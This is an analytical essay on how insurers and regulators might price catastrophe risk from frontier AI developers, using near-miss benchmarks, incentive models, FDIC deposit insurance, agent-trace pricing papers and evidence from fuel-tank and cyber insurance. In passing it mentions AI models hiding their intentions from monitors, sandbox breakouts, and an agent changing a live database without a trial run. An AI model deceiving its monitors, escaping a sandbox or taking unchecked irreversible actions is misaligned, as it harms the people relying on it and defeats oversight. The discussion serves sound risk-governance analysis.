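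That last condition matters a lot when there are only a few firms. The average in the table includes C's own rate, so if C cut its rate from 8 to 6, the average would fall to 5.3 and C would save about $2.1 million. If the regulator compared C only with A and B, whose average is 5, the same cut would save C $4 million.

Shleifer recognized that firms could defeat his method by colluding. If the three developers all dropped a $6 million safety measure and their rates doubled, each would save $6 million and pay the same charge as before. A handful of frontier developers could coordinate this more easily than hundreds of hospitals or water companies. A peer average also discourages developers from helping one another. When C cuts its rate to 6 in the example, A's charge rises by about $0.8 million and B's by about $1.3 million, so either would lose money by giving C a safety technique that worked.

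A regulator could deter collusion by raising the standard charge in proportion to the industry's average rate. If all three rates doubled, the standard charge would become $40 million and the developers would pay $33.3 million, $40 million and $46.7 million. But a change in monitoring that doubled the counts would also raise everyone's charge. The regulator can't avoid both errors unless it has some other way to tell a real increase in danger from an increase in reporting.

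Comparing a developer with its own past produces the worst result in the table. C is the most dangerous of the three but pays the least, because it was even worse last year. This benchmark also gives little reward for lasting improvement. A developer that permanently cuts its rate from 8 to 4 saves $5 million in the first year and nothing after that, because the better rate becomes its new benchmark. With a fixed benchmark of 5, it would save $8 million every year.

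A developer also pays little if its rate worsens slowly. If the rate rises by 10% a year, the developer pays $21 million each year, even though the rate doubles in a little over seven years. A developer that had no near misses last year has a benchmark of zero, so the formula can't produce a charge for it. A developer's own past is useful for spotting a sudden change that needs investigation, but it's a poor basis for the price.

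### Floors, caps and the date of payment

With β at 0.5, the minimum charge is half the standard charge, or $10 million, which a developer with no near misses pays. The formula sets no maximum, so with a fixed benchmark of 5, a developer with a rate of 50 would pay $110 million. A cap keeps the charge affordable and limits the effect of counting errors on it, but also removes the incentive to prevent further near misses once a developer reaches the cap. A $40 million cap would take effect at a rate of 15, so the sixteenth near miss would add nothing to the charge. The insurer could address this by refusing to cover new deployments once a developer reaches the cap.

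Some insurers would prefer a few fixed price levels, which are easier to explain. But if a developer pays $18 million up to the benchmark and $26 million above it, the near miss that exceeds the benchmark adds $8 million and the others add nothing, so the developer would fight hard over how to classify it. Under the formula with a fixed benchmark of 5, every near miss below the cap adds $2 million.

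The simplest way to collect the adjustment is through next year's premium, as workers' compensation insurers do. A developer can escape the adjustment by changing insurers, unless insurers share their records. A retrospective bill at the end of the year applies to the period the insurer measured, but the developer might no longer be able to pay it.

An insurer can avoid that problem by collecting the maximum up front and refunding the difference. If the developers in the example each paid $40 million in January, A would get $22 million back in December. At an 8% cost of capital, that delay would cost A about $1.8 million. The insurer would also have a financial reason to find fault with A's record, so an independent party should score it.

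A forfeitable deposit is useful when the penalty is larger than the annual charge. The developer leaves money with a neutral party and loses some or all of it for breaking the agreed rules. In the earlier example of a developer that hides near misses, the penalty had to be at least $15 million. A deposit of that size would guarantee payment and have a capital cost of about $1.2 million a year for the developer. Deposits become much more expensive when violations are hard to detect.

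### How noise limits the adjustment

The number of near misses varies by chance. If they occur independently and the true rates of A and B are 4 and 6 a year, A will have more near misses than B in about one year in five. The charge for a developer with a true rate of 5 would move by about $4.5 million in a typical year through chance alone. Doubling β would double those swings. Averaging three years of counts would reduce them by about 40%, but the charge would respond more slowly to a change in the true rate.

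The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this trade-off in 1987, in a model of an employer that can't see how hard a worker tries. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a share β of the worker's measured output. A larger share encourages more effort but also exposes the worker to more luck, and the worker wants compensation for that risk. In the simplest version of their model, the best share is:

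β = 1 ÷ (1 + r × c × σ²)

In this formula, r is the worker's aversion to risk, c is how quickly effort becomes more costly and σ² is the variance of the noise in measured output. Effort e costs the worker c × e² ÷ 2, so a worker with a share of β chooses e = β ÷ c. The risk costs the worker r × β² × σ² ÷ 2. The best share maximizes output minus these two costs.

This β is a share of measured output, so it isn't in the same unit as the β in the charge formula. The two are equal if the standard charge equals the full expected harm at the benchmark and harm is proportional to near misses. Otherwise, they can be very different. If the expected harm at the benchmark is $500 million and the standard charge is $20 million, a β of 0.5 in the charge formula makes the developer pay just 2% of any increase in expected harm.

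We can apply the model to an AI developer by treating a reduction in expected harm as the developer's output. Suppose c is 0.1 per million dollars, so a $10 million reduction costs the developer $5 million. Suppose r is 0.01 per million dollars, so the developer would pay $4.5 million to avoid a random gain or loss with a standard deviation of $30 million.

| Illustrative measure of performance | Standard deviation of the noise | Best share |
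|---|---|---|
| Precise near-miss measure | $10 million | 0.91 |
| Noisy near-miss measure | $30 million | 0.53 |
| Actual losses, with a 1% chance of $2 billion | $199 million | 0.02 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the model assumes normally distributed noise, and losses from rare catastrophes are far from normally distributed. Still, it gives another reason not to base the charge on actual losses, besides their tiny credibility weight under Bühlmann's rule.

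A large developer is probably much less risk-averse than this example assumes. A company with $20 billion of revenue has little reason to pay $4.5 million to avoid a $30 million swing. If r were a hundredth as large, the best share would be 0.99 for the noisy near-miss measure and 0.72 even for actual losses. Noise alone is therefore a weak argument for a low β at a frontier developer, and the dangers that nobody measures are a stronger argument.

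### Paying for what can be measured

In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom extended their model to workers with several tasks. If an employer rewards one task and can't measure another, the worker moves effort to the rewarded one. Their example was teachers paid according to test scores, who may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The best reward for the measured task can then be small or even zero, however accurately the employer measures it.

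Suppose the illustrative developer has ten safety researchers. Each one working to prevent sandbox breakouts reduces expected harm by $1 million a year and the charge by $0.5 million. Each one studying whether models hide their intentions reduces expected harm by $3 million but has no effect on the charge. With five researchers on each problem, the total reduction in expected harm is $20 million. If the developer moves all ten to breakouts, its near-miss rate improves and its charge falls by a further $2.5 million, but expected harm rises by $10 million.

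A lower β reduces this temptation but also weakens the reward for preventing breakouts. The regulator could instead try to measure the neglected work, perhaps by having auditors test whether monitors catch deliberate deception. If it can't, it could require a minimum amount of that work as a condition of cover or a license, and base the charge only on what it can measure. That seems the better approach for frontier AI, since the dangers that are hardest to measure may well be the worst.

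### What American banks pay for deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays insured depositors when an American bank fails, has charged banks based on their risk since the 1990s. It sets a rate for each bank in basis points (hundredths of a percent) and multiplies that rate by the bank's assessment base, roughly its assets minus its equity.

If a bank's assets are below $10 billion and the FDIC has insured it for five years or more, its rate depends on published financial ratios and CAMELS ratings, according to S&P Global. CAMELS ratings are supervisors' grades for a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Larger banks have a more complex scorecard that also includes how much a failure could cost the FDIC.

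Initial rates for established community banks range from 5 to 32 basis points, according to the Kansas City Fed. At these rates, a hypothetical bank with a $5 billion base would pay between $2.5 million and $16 million a year. The riskiest bank pays more than six times as much as the safest, whereas C pays only 1.4 times as much as A under the fixed benchmark.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed lower assessment rates. The proposal, open for comment until August 31, would cut small banks' initial rates by 2 basis points and raise the limit for counting as small from $10 billion to $30 billion (Orrick, 2026). The higher limit would move 76 banks to the small-bank method (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In total, the proposal would cut the industry's annual bill by $4 billion, or roughly a third (Hill, 2026, *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts*).

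The FDIC would cut its charges because its insurance fund has recovered, not because individual banks have become safer. The safest small banks would pay 40% less and the riskiest 6% less. But the gap between them would still be 27 basis points, so a bank would save as much as before by improving its score. A regulator of AI developers could likewise set the general level of charges by how much money it needs and base the differences between developers on risk.

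The Times Leader editorial *Americans rely on deposit insurance. Now is the time to fortify it* argues against the cut because banks can better afford to build up the fund while they are profitable than after a wave of failures, when the FDIC would have to ask them for more money. This objection is reasonable, but it concerns the size of the fund and has little bearing on whether the scores measure risk well.

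Banks have also disputed the scores themselves. In one case, the FDIC (2020) raised a large bank's score by 5 points because of its concentration of higher-risk assets, including securities backed by pools of corporate loans. The bank argued that those securities were safer than their classification implied and that the scorecard exaggerated the likely loss if the bank failed. The FDIC refused to withdraw the adjustment. AI developers would bring similar disputes, and a regulator would have much less evidence to settle them with.

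A revised rating system can also change a bank's charge even if the bank's condition stays the same. In December 2026, regulators finalized a revision of a key rating system, probably CAMELS, as one of several steps to give less weight to nonfinancial considerations (Hill, 2026, in *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*).

The June proposal includes a discount for large banks that prepare for their own failure. According to Compliance Alliance, the discount could reach 1 basis point, half of it for showing that they can fill a virtual data room with information that would help the FDIC sell them. On a $100 billion base, half a basis point is $5 million a year. The discount rewards banks for reducing the cost of a failure rather than its likelihood. An AI regulator could offer something similar to developers that show they can quickly withdraw a dangerous model from all their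 customers.

Risk-based rates don't cover every loss. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the government protected their uninsured depositors too. The FDIC estimated in March 2024 that protecting them accounted for $19.2 billion of its $22.5 billion loss. As the law requires, it recovered the money from other banks through a special assessment. The quarterly rate was 3.36 basis points of a bank's uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, after some exclusions, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FDIC later reduced the rate for the eighth payment to 2.97 basis points and promised to credit banks for any excess.

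A bank with $10 billion of deposits subject to this assessment would have paid about $26 million over the eight quarters, regardless of how its managers had behaved. Like the retrospective premium for nuclear plants, the assessment raised a lot of money but didn't charge riskier banks a higher rate.

The FDIC can check its scores against real failures, which is its main advantage over an AI regulator. Nearly 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013, so the FDIC could see which ratios had predicted trouble. An AI regulator could copy the FDIC's scorecards, appeals and separate treatment of severity, but it has no past catastrophes from which to learn how to weight each part of the score.

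### Pricing an agent's actions

Two 2026 papers propose charging for what AI agents do, in much finer detail than an annual near-miss rate allows. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price each task from its trace, the log of the agent's actions. They argue that a price for the model alone can't be accurate, because the same action may be harmless for one customer and very costly for another.

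The method gives each action a risk score based on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens and how clearly the logs would link it to a loss. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, score zero. A formula turns the scores into a probability of failure, which the insurer combines with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

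In one worked example, a coding agent repairs some software and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. Nearly all the risk comes from the database change. The formula gives a 22% chance of failure and an expected loss of $6,453, based on a possible loss of $29,200. Xu and colleagues then calculate the premium as 1.05 times the expected loss, plus 0.3 times the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, plus $50. This comes to $12,324, or 42% of the possible loss. At that price, the customer should stop the agent and do a trial run first. The paper recommends such interventions whenever they would prevent more expected loss than they cost.

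In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, pricing from traces reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. The simulation generated the agent's actions from each task's true chance of failure, with a little random noise, so the actions were bound to reveal the risk and the large reduction is unsurprising. On 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score was a much weaker guide. In a pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run would have the higher score only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

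Xu and colleagues applied their method to 1,000 real runs from SWE-smith, a collection of software tasks, and assigned dollar losses using fixed rules rather than real insurance claims. Reviewing the riskiest 19% of runs before any damage occurred reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. Pricing alone didn't reduce these losses, but the test assumed that customers wouldn't change their behavior in response to the price. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. Xu and colleagues say this supports the labels but not the size of the losses, and that nobody should use the results as final insurance rates.

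In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) considers how a company running an agent might evade a toll on each risky action. If an agent issues $1,000 of refunds and the toll is 50% of anything above $100 in each session, the company could split the refunds evenly among ten sessions and pay nothing. Chen's solution is to add up everything under the same owner's control and charge 50% of the total, or $500. A frontier developer could similarly spread its agents among subsidiaries, so an insurer should measure exposure for the whole group.

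Companies could also benefit from unreliable software. If an agent's command is so badly formed that the system rejects it, a poorly written contract might count this as a safe result and charge nothing. In Chen's example, a working agent earns the company $1,350 per action but incurs an average toll of $7,131, for a loss of about $5,780. An agent whose commands always fail costs the company only $500. A fee of about $5,280 for each failed command would remove this advantage.

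Chen based the agent that always fails on a pilot in which the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid commands in all six runs. In a larger test the rate was about 36%. At that rate the company would still be better off than with a reliable model, but by much less. The toll is a bigger problem, because it is about five times the average loss from a destructive action. No sensible company would run either agent on those terms, so the example is better evidence about loopholes than about what an insurer could charge.

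Chen also considers a company that declares a reliable model but uses a cheaper, less reliable one. As with hidden near misses, the minimum penalty is the amount the lie saves divided by the chance of detection. If the lie saves $200 in tolls and the insurer has a 30% chance of noticing, the penalty must be at least $667. Chen proves that the contract gives companies no reason to cheat in any of the five ways the paper considers, if the insurer has some chance of detecting every profitable lie and the company uses the same model for the whole contract. The proof doesn't cover companies that manipulate the data used to set the tolls, and Chen notes that a contract nobody can cheat may still permit unsafe agents.

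### From small losses to catastrophes

Both papers deal mainly with losses such as bad refunds and damaged databases, which are common enough for an insurer to learn from. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with defined tasks and permissions, excluding open-ended exploration, self-improving systems and agents that set their own goals. The excluded cases make up much of what a catastrophe insurer would worry about at a frontier developer.

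They also give a formula for the number of comparable tasks that would guarantee that prices based on traces beat a flat price. If tasks differ only in their chance of causing a loss of fixed size, reducing the standard deviation of that chance from 20 percentage points to 1 multiplies that number by 160,000. Fewer tasks might be enough in practice because the formula is conservative, but catastrophe risks probably vary by far less than 1 percentage point from one task to another.

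More customers wouldn't protect the insurer from a shared failure either. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty model update causes losses for every customer at once. Xu and colleagues prove that an insurer that can't cover those losses has at least about a 1% chance of failing each year, however many customers it has. They conclude that insurers would need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support for such losses, even if they priced each task perfectly.

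Chen's penalty rule becomes impractical when only a catastrophe would expose the cheating. Suppose a developer can reduce its annual charge from $26 million to $18 million by hiding a serious flaw, and the catastrophe that would reveal it has a 1% annual chance. The penalty would have to be at least $800 million, and the company might already be bankrupt when it came due. A deposit of that size would guarantee payment, but at 8% a year it would cost the developer $64 million annually, more than three times the standard charge.

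## Whether the price makes developers take more care

A premium that follows a developer's risk may not change the developer's behavior, because the developer has a financial reason to take a precaution only if the precaution saves it more than it costs. The saving depends on how the insurer sets the price and on what the developer would have lost without insurance. The economist Steven Shavell modelled both in papers on liability and insurance, starting in 1979.

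### What a developer saves by taking care

Suppose a small AI developer has $500 million in assets and a 2% annual chance of causing $2 billion of harm. It can cut that chance to 1% by spending $10 million a year. This lowers the expected harm from $40 million to $20 million a year, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs.

Without insurance, the developer can lose only the $500 million it owns. The precaution would cut its expected loss from $10 million to $5 million but cost $10 million, so the developer doesn't take it. The developer would need at least $1 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

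Full insurance at a flat premium protects the victims but removes even the $5 million saving. If the premium follows the risk, the precaution lowers it by $20 million, so the developer buys the precaution. The insurer replaces a bill the developer could never pay with a yearly premium it can afford.

Insurers will usually see only part of an improvement. If the insurer detects 40% of it and lowers the premium to match, the developer would save only $8 million by spending $10 million, so it still doesn't make the improvement. In this example, the premium must reflect at least half of the improvement for the developer to recover its spending.

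| Illustrative arrangement | What the developer saves | Does it spend $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million | No |
| Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Full cover, price captures 40% of the improvement | $8 million | No |
| Full cover, price captures all of the improvement | $20 million | Yes |

A price that captures less than half of the improvement can still encourage cheaper precautions. If the same precaution cost $7 million, the developer would buy it under the 40% price but not without insurance. But if the price captured less than a quarter of the improvement, the developer would save less by taking the precaution than the $5 million it would save without insurance.

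Without insurance, a developer that could pay the whole $2 billion would save the full $20 million by making the improvement. Insurance therefore weakens its incentive if the premium falls by less than that. The same policy could make a poor developer more careful and a rich one less careful.

A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself, can make up for a price that captures too little of an improvement in safety. Suppose the small developer must pay the first $400 million of any loss. The precaution then saves it $4 million in expected deductible payments. The insurer covers the other $1.6 billion, and a price that captures 40% of the improvement saves the developer a further $6.4 million. The total saving is $10.4 million, just enough to justify the precaution.

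The small developer would not buy this insurance unless required to. Even with the precaution, the pure premium for full cover would be $20 million, while going uninsured costs the developer only $10 million a year on average.

A regulator could instead require the developer to hold $2 billion in assets. The developer would then save the full $20 million by taking the precaution, and nobody would have to measure how careful it was. But at an 8% cost of capital, holding the extra $1.5 billion would cost the developer $120 million a year. Citing Shavell and later work, Trout notes that an asset requirement may work better when a firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance may work better when the firm mainly controls the size of the harm.

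In 1990, the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out a complication in Shavell's result. When a firm that might go bankrupt spends money on care, its victims may bear part of the expense, because that money won't be there for them to claim. This makes care cheaper for the firm, but the effect is small for rare disasters. In the example, there is a 1% chance that the $10 million spent on care would otherwise have gone to victims, so the effect is worth $100,000 to the developer.

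### Evidence from fuel tanks

The clearest evidence that risk-based premiums can prevent accidents comes from American gas stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to show they could pay to clean up a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered owners at a price unrelated to their risk.

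By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, so owners there turned to private insurers, which charged less for safer tanks. The share of Michigan's tanks that leaked then fell by more than 20% relative to nearby states that had kept their funds. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which saved around $400 million at an average of $125,000 per cleanup. They attribute the drop to owners closing or replacing leak-prone tanks before they failed.

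In studies of insurance, it is often hard to separate moral hazard from adverse selection. An earlier study found that Kansas banks with state deposit insurance failed more often than banks without it, but its results didn't show whether insurance had made banks reckless or attracted banks that already were. The Michigan case avoids most of this problem because the state funds were such a good deal that safe and risky owners alike used them, and when Michigan's fund closed, all its users lost coverage at once. Michigan also expected more leaks than other states when it closed the fund, so the closure is unlikely to have been a response to falling risk.

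Owners with risk-based premiums might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. But federal law set a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, so hiding probably doesn't explain most of the fall.

This is good evidence that risk-based cover works better than flat-price cover, but the study doesn't compare either with no insurance. The private premiums also reflected both past losses and an assessment of future risk, so the 20% can't be credited to experience rating alone. A companion article, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), compares insurance with other policies. It finds that fines give small tank owners too little reason to take care, because the owners can avoid paying by going bankrupt, and that insurance can restore the incentive. The small developer with $500 million poses the same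 problem.

Fuel tank risk is much easier to price than frontier AI risk. An insurer can find out whether a tank is made of bare steel, which corrodes, or fiberglass, which doesn't. American tanks have about 6,300 new leaks a year, so insurers can also learn which kinds fail. Pricing based on this knowledge would correspond to capturing most of the improvement in the illustrative example. No one yet knows which features of an AI developer similarly raise the risk of a catastrophe.

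### Evidence from pollution and workplace injuries

The evidence from environmental liability insurance in China is less encouraging. Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found evidence of moral hazard among insured firms, according to Trout, and a 2023 study by Beibei Shi and colleagues found at best a weak benefit. So insurance can make firms less careful, as Shavell's model predicts when premiums don't depend closely enough on how much care firms take.

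Trout explains the mixed results by the type of risk, arguing that insurance tends to increase frequent, minor pollution but reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. The tank studies don't fit this explanation well. Elsewhere he defines a catastrophe as a rare accident costing more than $100 million, but the average tank leak cost $125,000 and leaks happened thousands of times a year. Michigan's experience is better evidence that insurers can reduce common accidents when they can see what causes them.

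Workers' compensation is the obvious place to look for the effects of experience rating, but its results are hard to interpret because employers can lower their premiums either by preventing injuries or by discouraging workers from claiming. Suppose an employer reports all of its 100 injuries a year, then reports 80 after its insurer introduces experience rating. It may have prevented 20 injuries or hidden 20, and the insurer's data would look the same either way.

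A useful study would therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on claims. Deaths are the best candidate, because employers can rarely hide them. If claims for sprains fell by 20% but deaths and amputations didn't change, much of the drop would probably reflect less reporting rather than fewer injuries. A study of car insurance by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) looked at traffic deaths and, by Trout's account, found strong evidence of moral hazard. A similar test at an AI developer would compare its own reports of near misses with events that outsiders could see.

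*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits workers' compensation with a large fall in workplace injuries. American states made employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. This evidence has the advantage of measuring injuries rather than claims, but it doesn't compare employers whose premiums followed their losses with employers whose premiums didn't. Machinery and working practices also changed a great deal over those two decades. If insurers did reduce injuries, their engineers may have contributed more than their pricing.

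### The warning from cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, say that the market grew but insurers mostly didn't do this. They expect the same to happen with AI insurance.

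Most cyber insurers based their premiums on a company's revenue and industry because they couldn't judge its security. In Shavell's terms, the premium reflected almost none of a company's improvement in security. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often didn't know which improvements to reward. Attackers changed their methods, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's. Insurers' records sometimes omitted which safeguards a company had in place when an attack succeeded, because the lawyers running the investigation didn't want a court to see that information.

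A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible, so it can save money by reducing either the harm or the chance that a court will hold its customer responsible. Legal fees were a large part of the cost of early data breaches. They averaged $1.07 million in one 2015 study, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach. Insurers therefore had good reason to bring in lawyers early and keep the findings confidential, even if the company then learned less about preventing the next attack.

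This could affect AI safety. Suppose the small developer in the earlier example is fully insured at a price that exactly follows its expected liability. For $3 million a year, lawyers can reduce the chance that a court holds it liable for a catastrophe from 100% to 40%.

| Illustrative spending | Cost | Pure premium | Total cost to the developer | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
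| Precaution only | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Lawyers only | $3 million | $16 million | $19 million | $40 million |
| Both | $13 million | $8 million | $21 million | $20 million |

The cheapest choice is to pay the lawyers and skip the precaution, which leaves the expected harm at $40 million. The insurer has priced its own risk correctly, but the price rewards the developer for reducing its liability rather than the harm. For the same reason, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable first.

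Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules imposed before any harm occurs, such as required tests, audits and incident reports, are likely to change developers' behavior much. They also concede that regulators will have many of the same difficulties as insurers. A regulator that can't tell which safeguards work will struggle to write good rules, just as an insurer will struggle to set good prices.

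Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. They point to cyber insurance, which also began with small amounts of cover and is now worth $16.6 billion a year in the United States. That growth doesn't show that insurance makes customers take more care. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that cyber insurance became a large business, but complain that its customers didn't become much safer. According to CSIS, the market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify what customers were doing.

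### Trout's reply

Trout wrote *Healthy Insurance Markets* partly to answer Schwarcz and Wolff. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if policymakers accepted his case. He says that he finished the underlying research before joining and that the company didn't pay for it.

His central idea is that insurance can have what he calls a net regulatory effect, where insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that the insurance creates. This is possible only if companies were taking too little care to begin with, because an insurer can't improve on a developer that already takes every worthwhile precaution.

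Trout wants insurers that can't price a developer's risk to make particular safeguards a condition of cover. In the example, the insurer could require the $10 million precaution without working out whether the discount should be $8 million or $20 million.

Cyber insurers have made some progress with such conditions. Trout says they now largely agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. They also scan customers' systems continuously, sometimes with help from cloud providers, instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire. He thinks AI insurers could do even better because testers can attack an AI system cheaply and repeatedly, unlike a nuclear plant.

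Conditions seem more promising than discounts, but they don't fully answer the critics. An insurer still needs to know which safeguards prevent catastrophes, and there's much less agreement about that than about multi-factor authentication. A condition also gives a developer no reason to do more than it requires. If insurers compete, the one with the easiest conditions may win the business.

Trout also argues that even crude prices discourage developers from deploying AI too widely. This is right in principle, but the effect may be tiny. If the illustrative developer passed its whole $80 million premium on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.4%, which would hardly slow the spread of AI.

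Insurers might also pay for research that no single developer would fund. Suppose a $30 million project would reduce expected losses by $20 million at each of three developers. None would fund it alone, but an insurer that covered all three could save $60 million in claims. Trout considers this one of insurers' main advantages, because developers can easily copy one another's safety research.

The insurer's incentives still depend on the law. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers every developer might prefer to keep standards low, since better practice at one developer could make the others look negligent. This is one of Trout's reasons for proposing liability without fault. Under that rule, lawyers in the illustrative example could do little to reduce the premium, and the developer would do best to buy the precaution. Like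 Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout also supports requiring developers to disclose risks and incidents.

### When the developer could pay for the harm

In 2025 Trout estimated that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He compared this with developers' finances and was surprised to find that being judgment-proof was probably not the main problem. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought a $20 billion bill could bankrupt several startups, but was less sure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which might be able to raise the money from investors. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion. Anthropic has since reported $16.3 billion in revenue for six months, so it is probably better able to pay than he assumed.

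This weakens the simplest case for insuring the largest developers. In Shavell's model, they already have the full $20 million saving, and insurance would reduce it unless the price fully reflected the improvement. Any benefit from insuring them must therefore come from correcting a problem other than a lack of money.

Overconfidence is one possibility. Suppose the head of a rich developer believes that its risk is a tenth of the true figure. In the example, he would think the precaution cut the annual chance of a $2 billion loss from 0.2% to 0.1%, an expected saving of only $2 million a year, so he would refuse to spend $10 million on it. If the precaution also cut the premium by $20 million, he would take it even though he still underestimated the risk, because he would see the saving in the company's accounts. This is a good argument for pricing the risk, though an overconfident developer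 is also unlikely to buy the insurance voluntarily.

Fear of going out of business can make a firm take more care or less. Trout describes a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners want their firm to survive to keep its future profits. The firm may take more care than is efficient if the main threat to its survival is a ruinous accident, but if the main threat is low profits, it takes even less care than a judgment-proof firm would in the basic model. An AI startup that is losing money and fears its competitors looks much more like the second case.

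Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help such a firm, even if the insurer could observe its care perfectly. Trout replies that they consider only premiums and ignore insurers' other tools, such as safety codes and refusing cover. Trout may be right, but is also conceding that the price alone would not do much.

### Racing for market share

When Trout wrote his paper, investors valued Anthropic at about 30 times its annual revenue, OpenAI at about 75 times and xAI at about 800 times. They were paying for a share of a future market, which gives developers a strong reason to release models quickly. Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or finished them only after releasing a model, as evidence that safety suffers.

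A $20 million saving is only 0.1% of the illustrative developer's $20 billion revenue. Suppose a new model would add $2 billion a year to the developer's profit, or about $5.5 million a day. A precaution that saved $20 million over the model's first year would then justify delaying its release by less than four days. If the delay also reduced the developer's chance of winning a $100 billion market by one percentage point, it would add an expected cost of $1 billion.

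The saving could still matter for precautions that cost money but don't delay a release. A developer might spend $10 million on more security staff or better monitoring if that cut its premium by $20 million, since it wouldn't fall behind its competitors by doing so. Price incentives are much less likely to persuade it to spend another month testing a model.

Trout writes that insurance would have no effect on the distortions caused by racing if insurers could influence developers only through accurate premiums. A developer would weigh the same expected loss against the same advantage as before, but would pay for the loss in installments through its premiums. He expects insurers to help by setting a minimum safety standard, because an insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race.

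A minimum standard changes competition between developers in a way that a price can't, because it requires all of them to take the same care. Suppose the illustrative developer would lose about $153 million in profit by testing for an extra four weeks if its competitors didn't do the same. Much of that loss would come from customers who chose a competitor's newer model. If every developer had to do the extra testing, those customers would have no newer model to switch to, and each developer's loss could be far smaller.

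### Refusing cover or suspending deployment

A surcharge would have to exceed $153 million, almost twice the $80 million premium, to persuade that developer to do the testing alone. An insurer could hardly justify this, because if skipping the tests raised the chance of a $2 billion claim by one percentage point, the insurer's expected cost would rise by only $20 million. The developer would pay a surcharge of that size and release the model without the tests.

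This might be the right decision if $2 billion were the worst possible harm and all of the $153 million were a benefit to society. But some of that profit would be taken from competitors, and the harm could be much larger than the policy limit. The insurer ignores harm above that limit, so refusing cover or stopping the release would do far more than any surcharge it was likely to set.

Stopping a deployment can also make sense when a surcharge would come too late. In the earlier example, a 90-day monitoring failure added $12 million to the expected loss on a $2 billion policy. A surcharge at the next renewal would penalize the developer after the dangerous period was over, whereas suspending the unmonitored agents until the monitoring worked again would remove most of the added risk.

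Suspension is also a much bigger threat than a higher premium. The illustrative developer earns about $55 million in revenue a day, so the lost revenue from a two-day shutdown of all its products would exceed its annual premium, and even a small chance of such a shutdown would get its managers' attention.

Refusing cover puts less pressure on a developer that doesn't need it. Trout says that general liability and cyber policies are practically a condition of doing business with large companies, but those policies have low limits and exclude many catastrophes. Unless the law required catastrophe cover, a developer that lost it could keep operating. The insurer might also be reluctant to refuse, because it would lose an $80 million premium.

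Heavy penalties again give developers a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a two-week suspension of all its products would cost the illustrative developer $300 million in profit, and it has a one in five chance of being caught if it hides the fault. The penalty for hiding the fault would have to be at least $1.5 billion to deter it. Suspending only the affected agents, which might bring in 5% of the profit, would cost the developer $15 million, so a penalty of $75 million would be enough. As with surcharges, insurers and regulators could also reserve the wider suspension for faults that their own inspectors find.

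## Adverse selection, compulsory cover and the choice of insurer

An insurer can surcharge, suspend or refuse only the developers that come to it for cover, and the safest ones may stay away. Suppose two developers each want the illustrative $2 billion policy. One has a 0.5% annual chance of a catastrophe that uses up the limit, and the other has a 2% chance. Their pure premiums are $10 million and $40 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both the average, $25 million. (The examples in this section leave out capital, uncertainty and expenses unless they mention them.)

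Suppose also that either developer would pay up to $1.25 to insure against $1 of expected loss. The safer one would then pay at most $12.5 million, so it declines the policy. With only the riskier developer left, the insurer expects to lose $15 million a year and raises the price to $40 million. The riskier developer would pay up to $50 million, so it keeps its policy. The safer one goes without cover, although any price between $10 million and $12.5 million would have suited both it and the insurer.

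### Letting developers sort themselves

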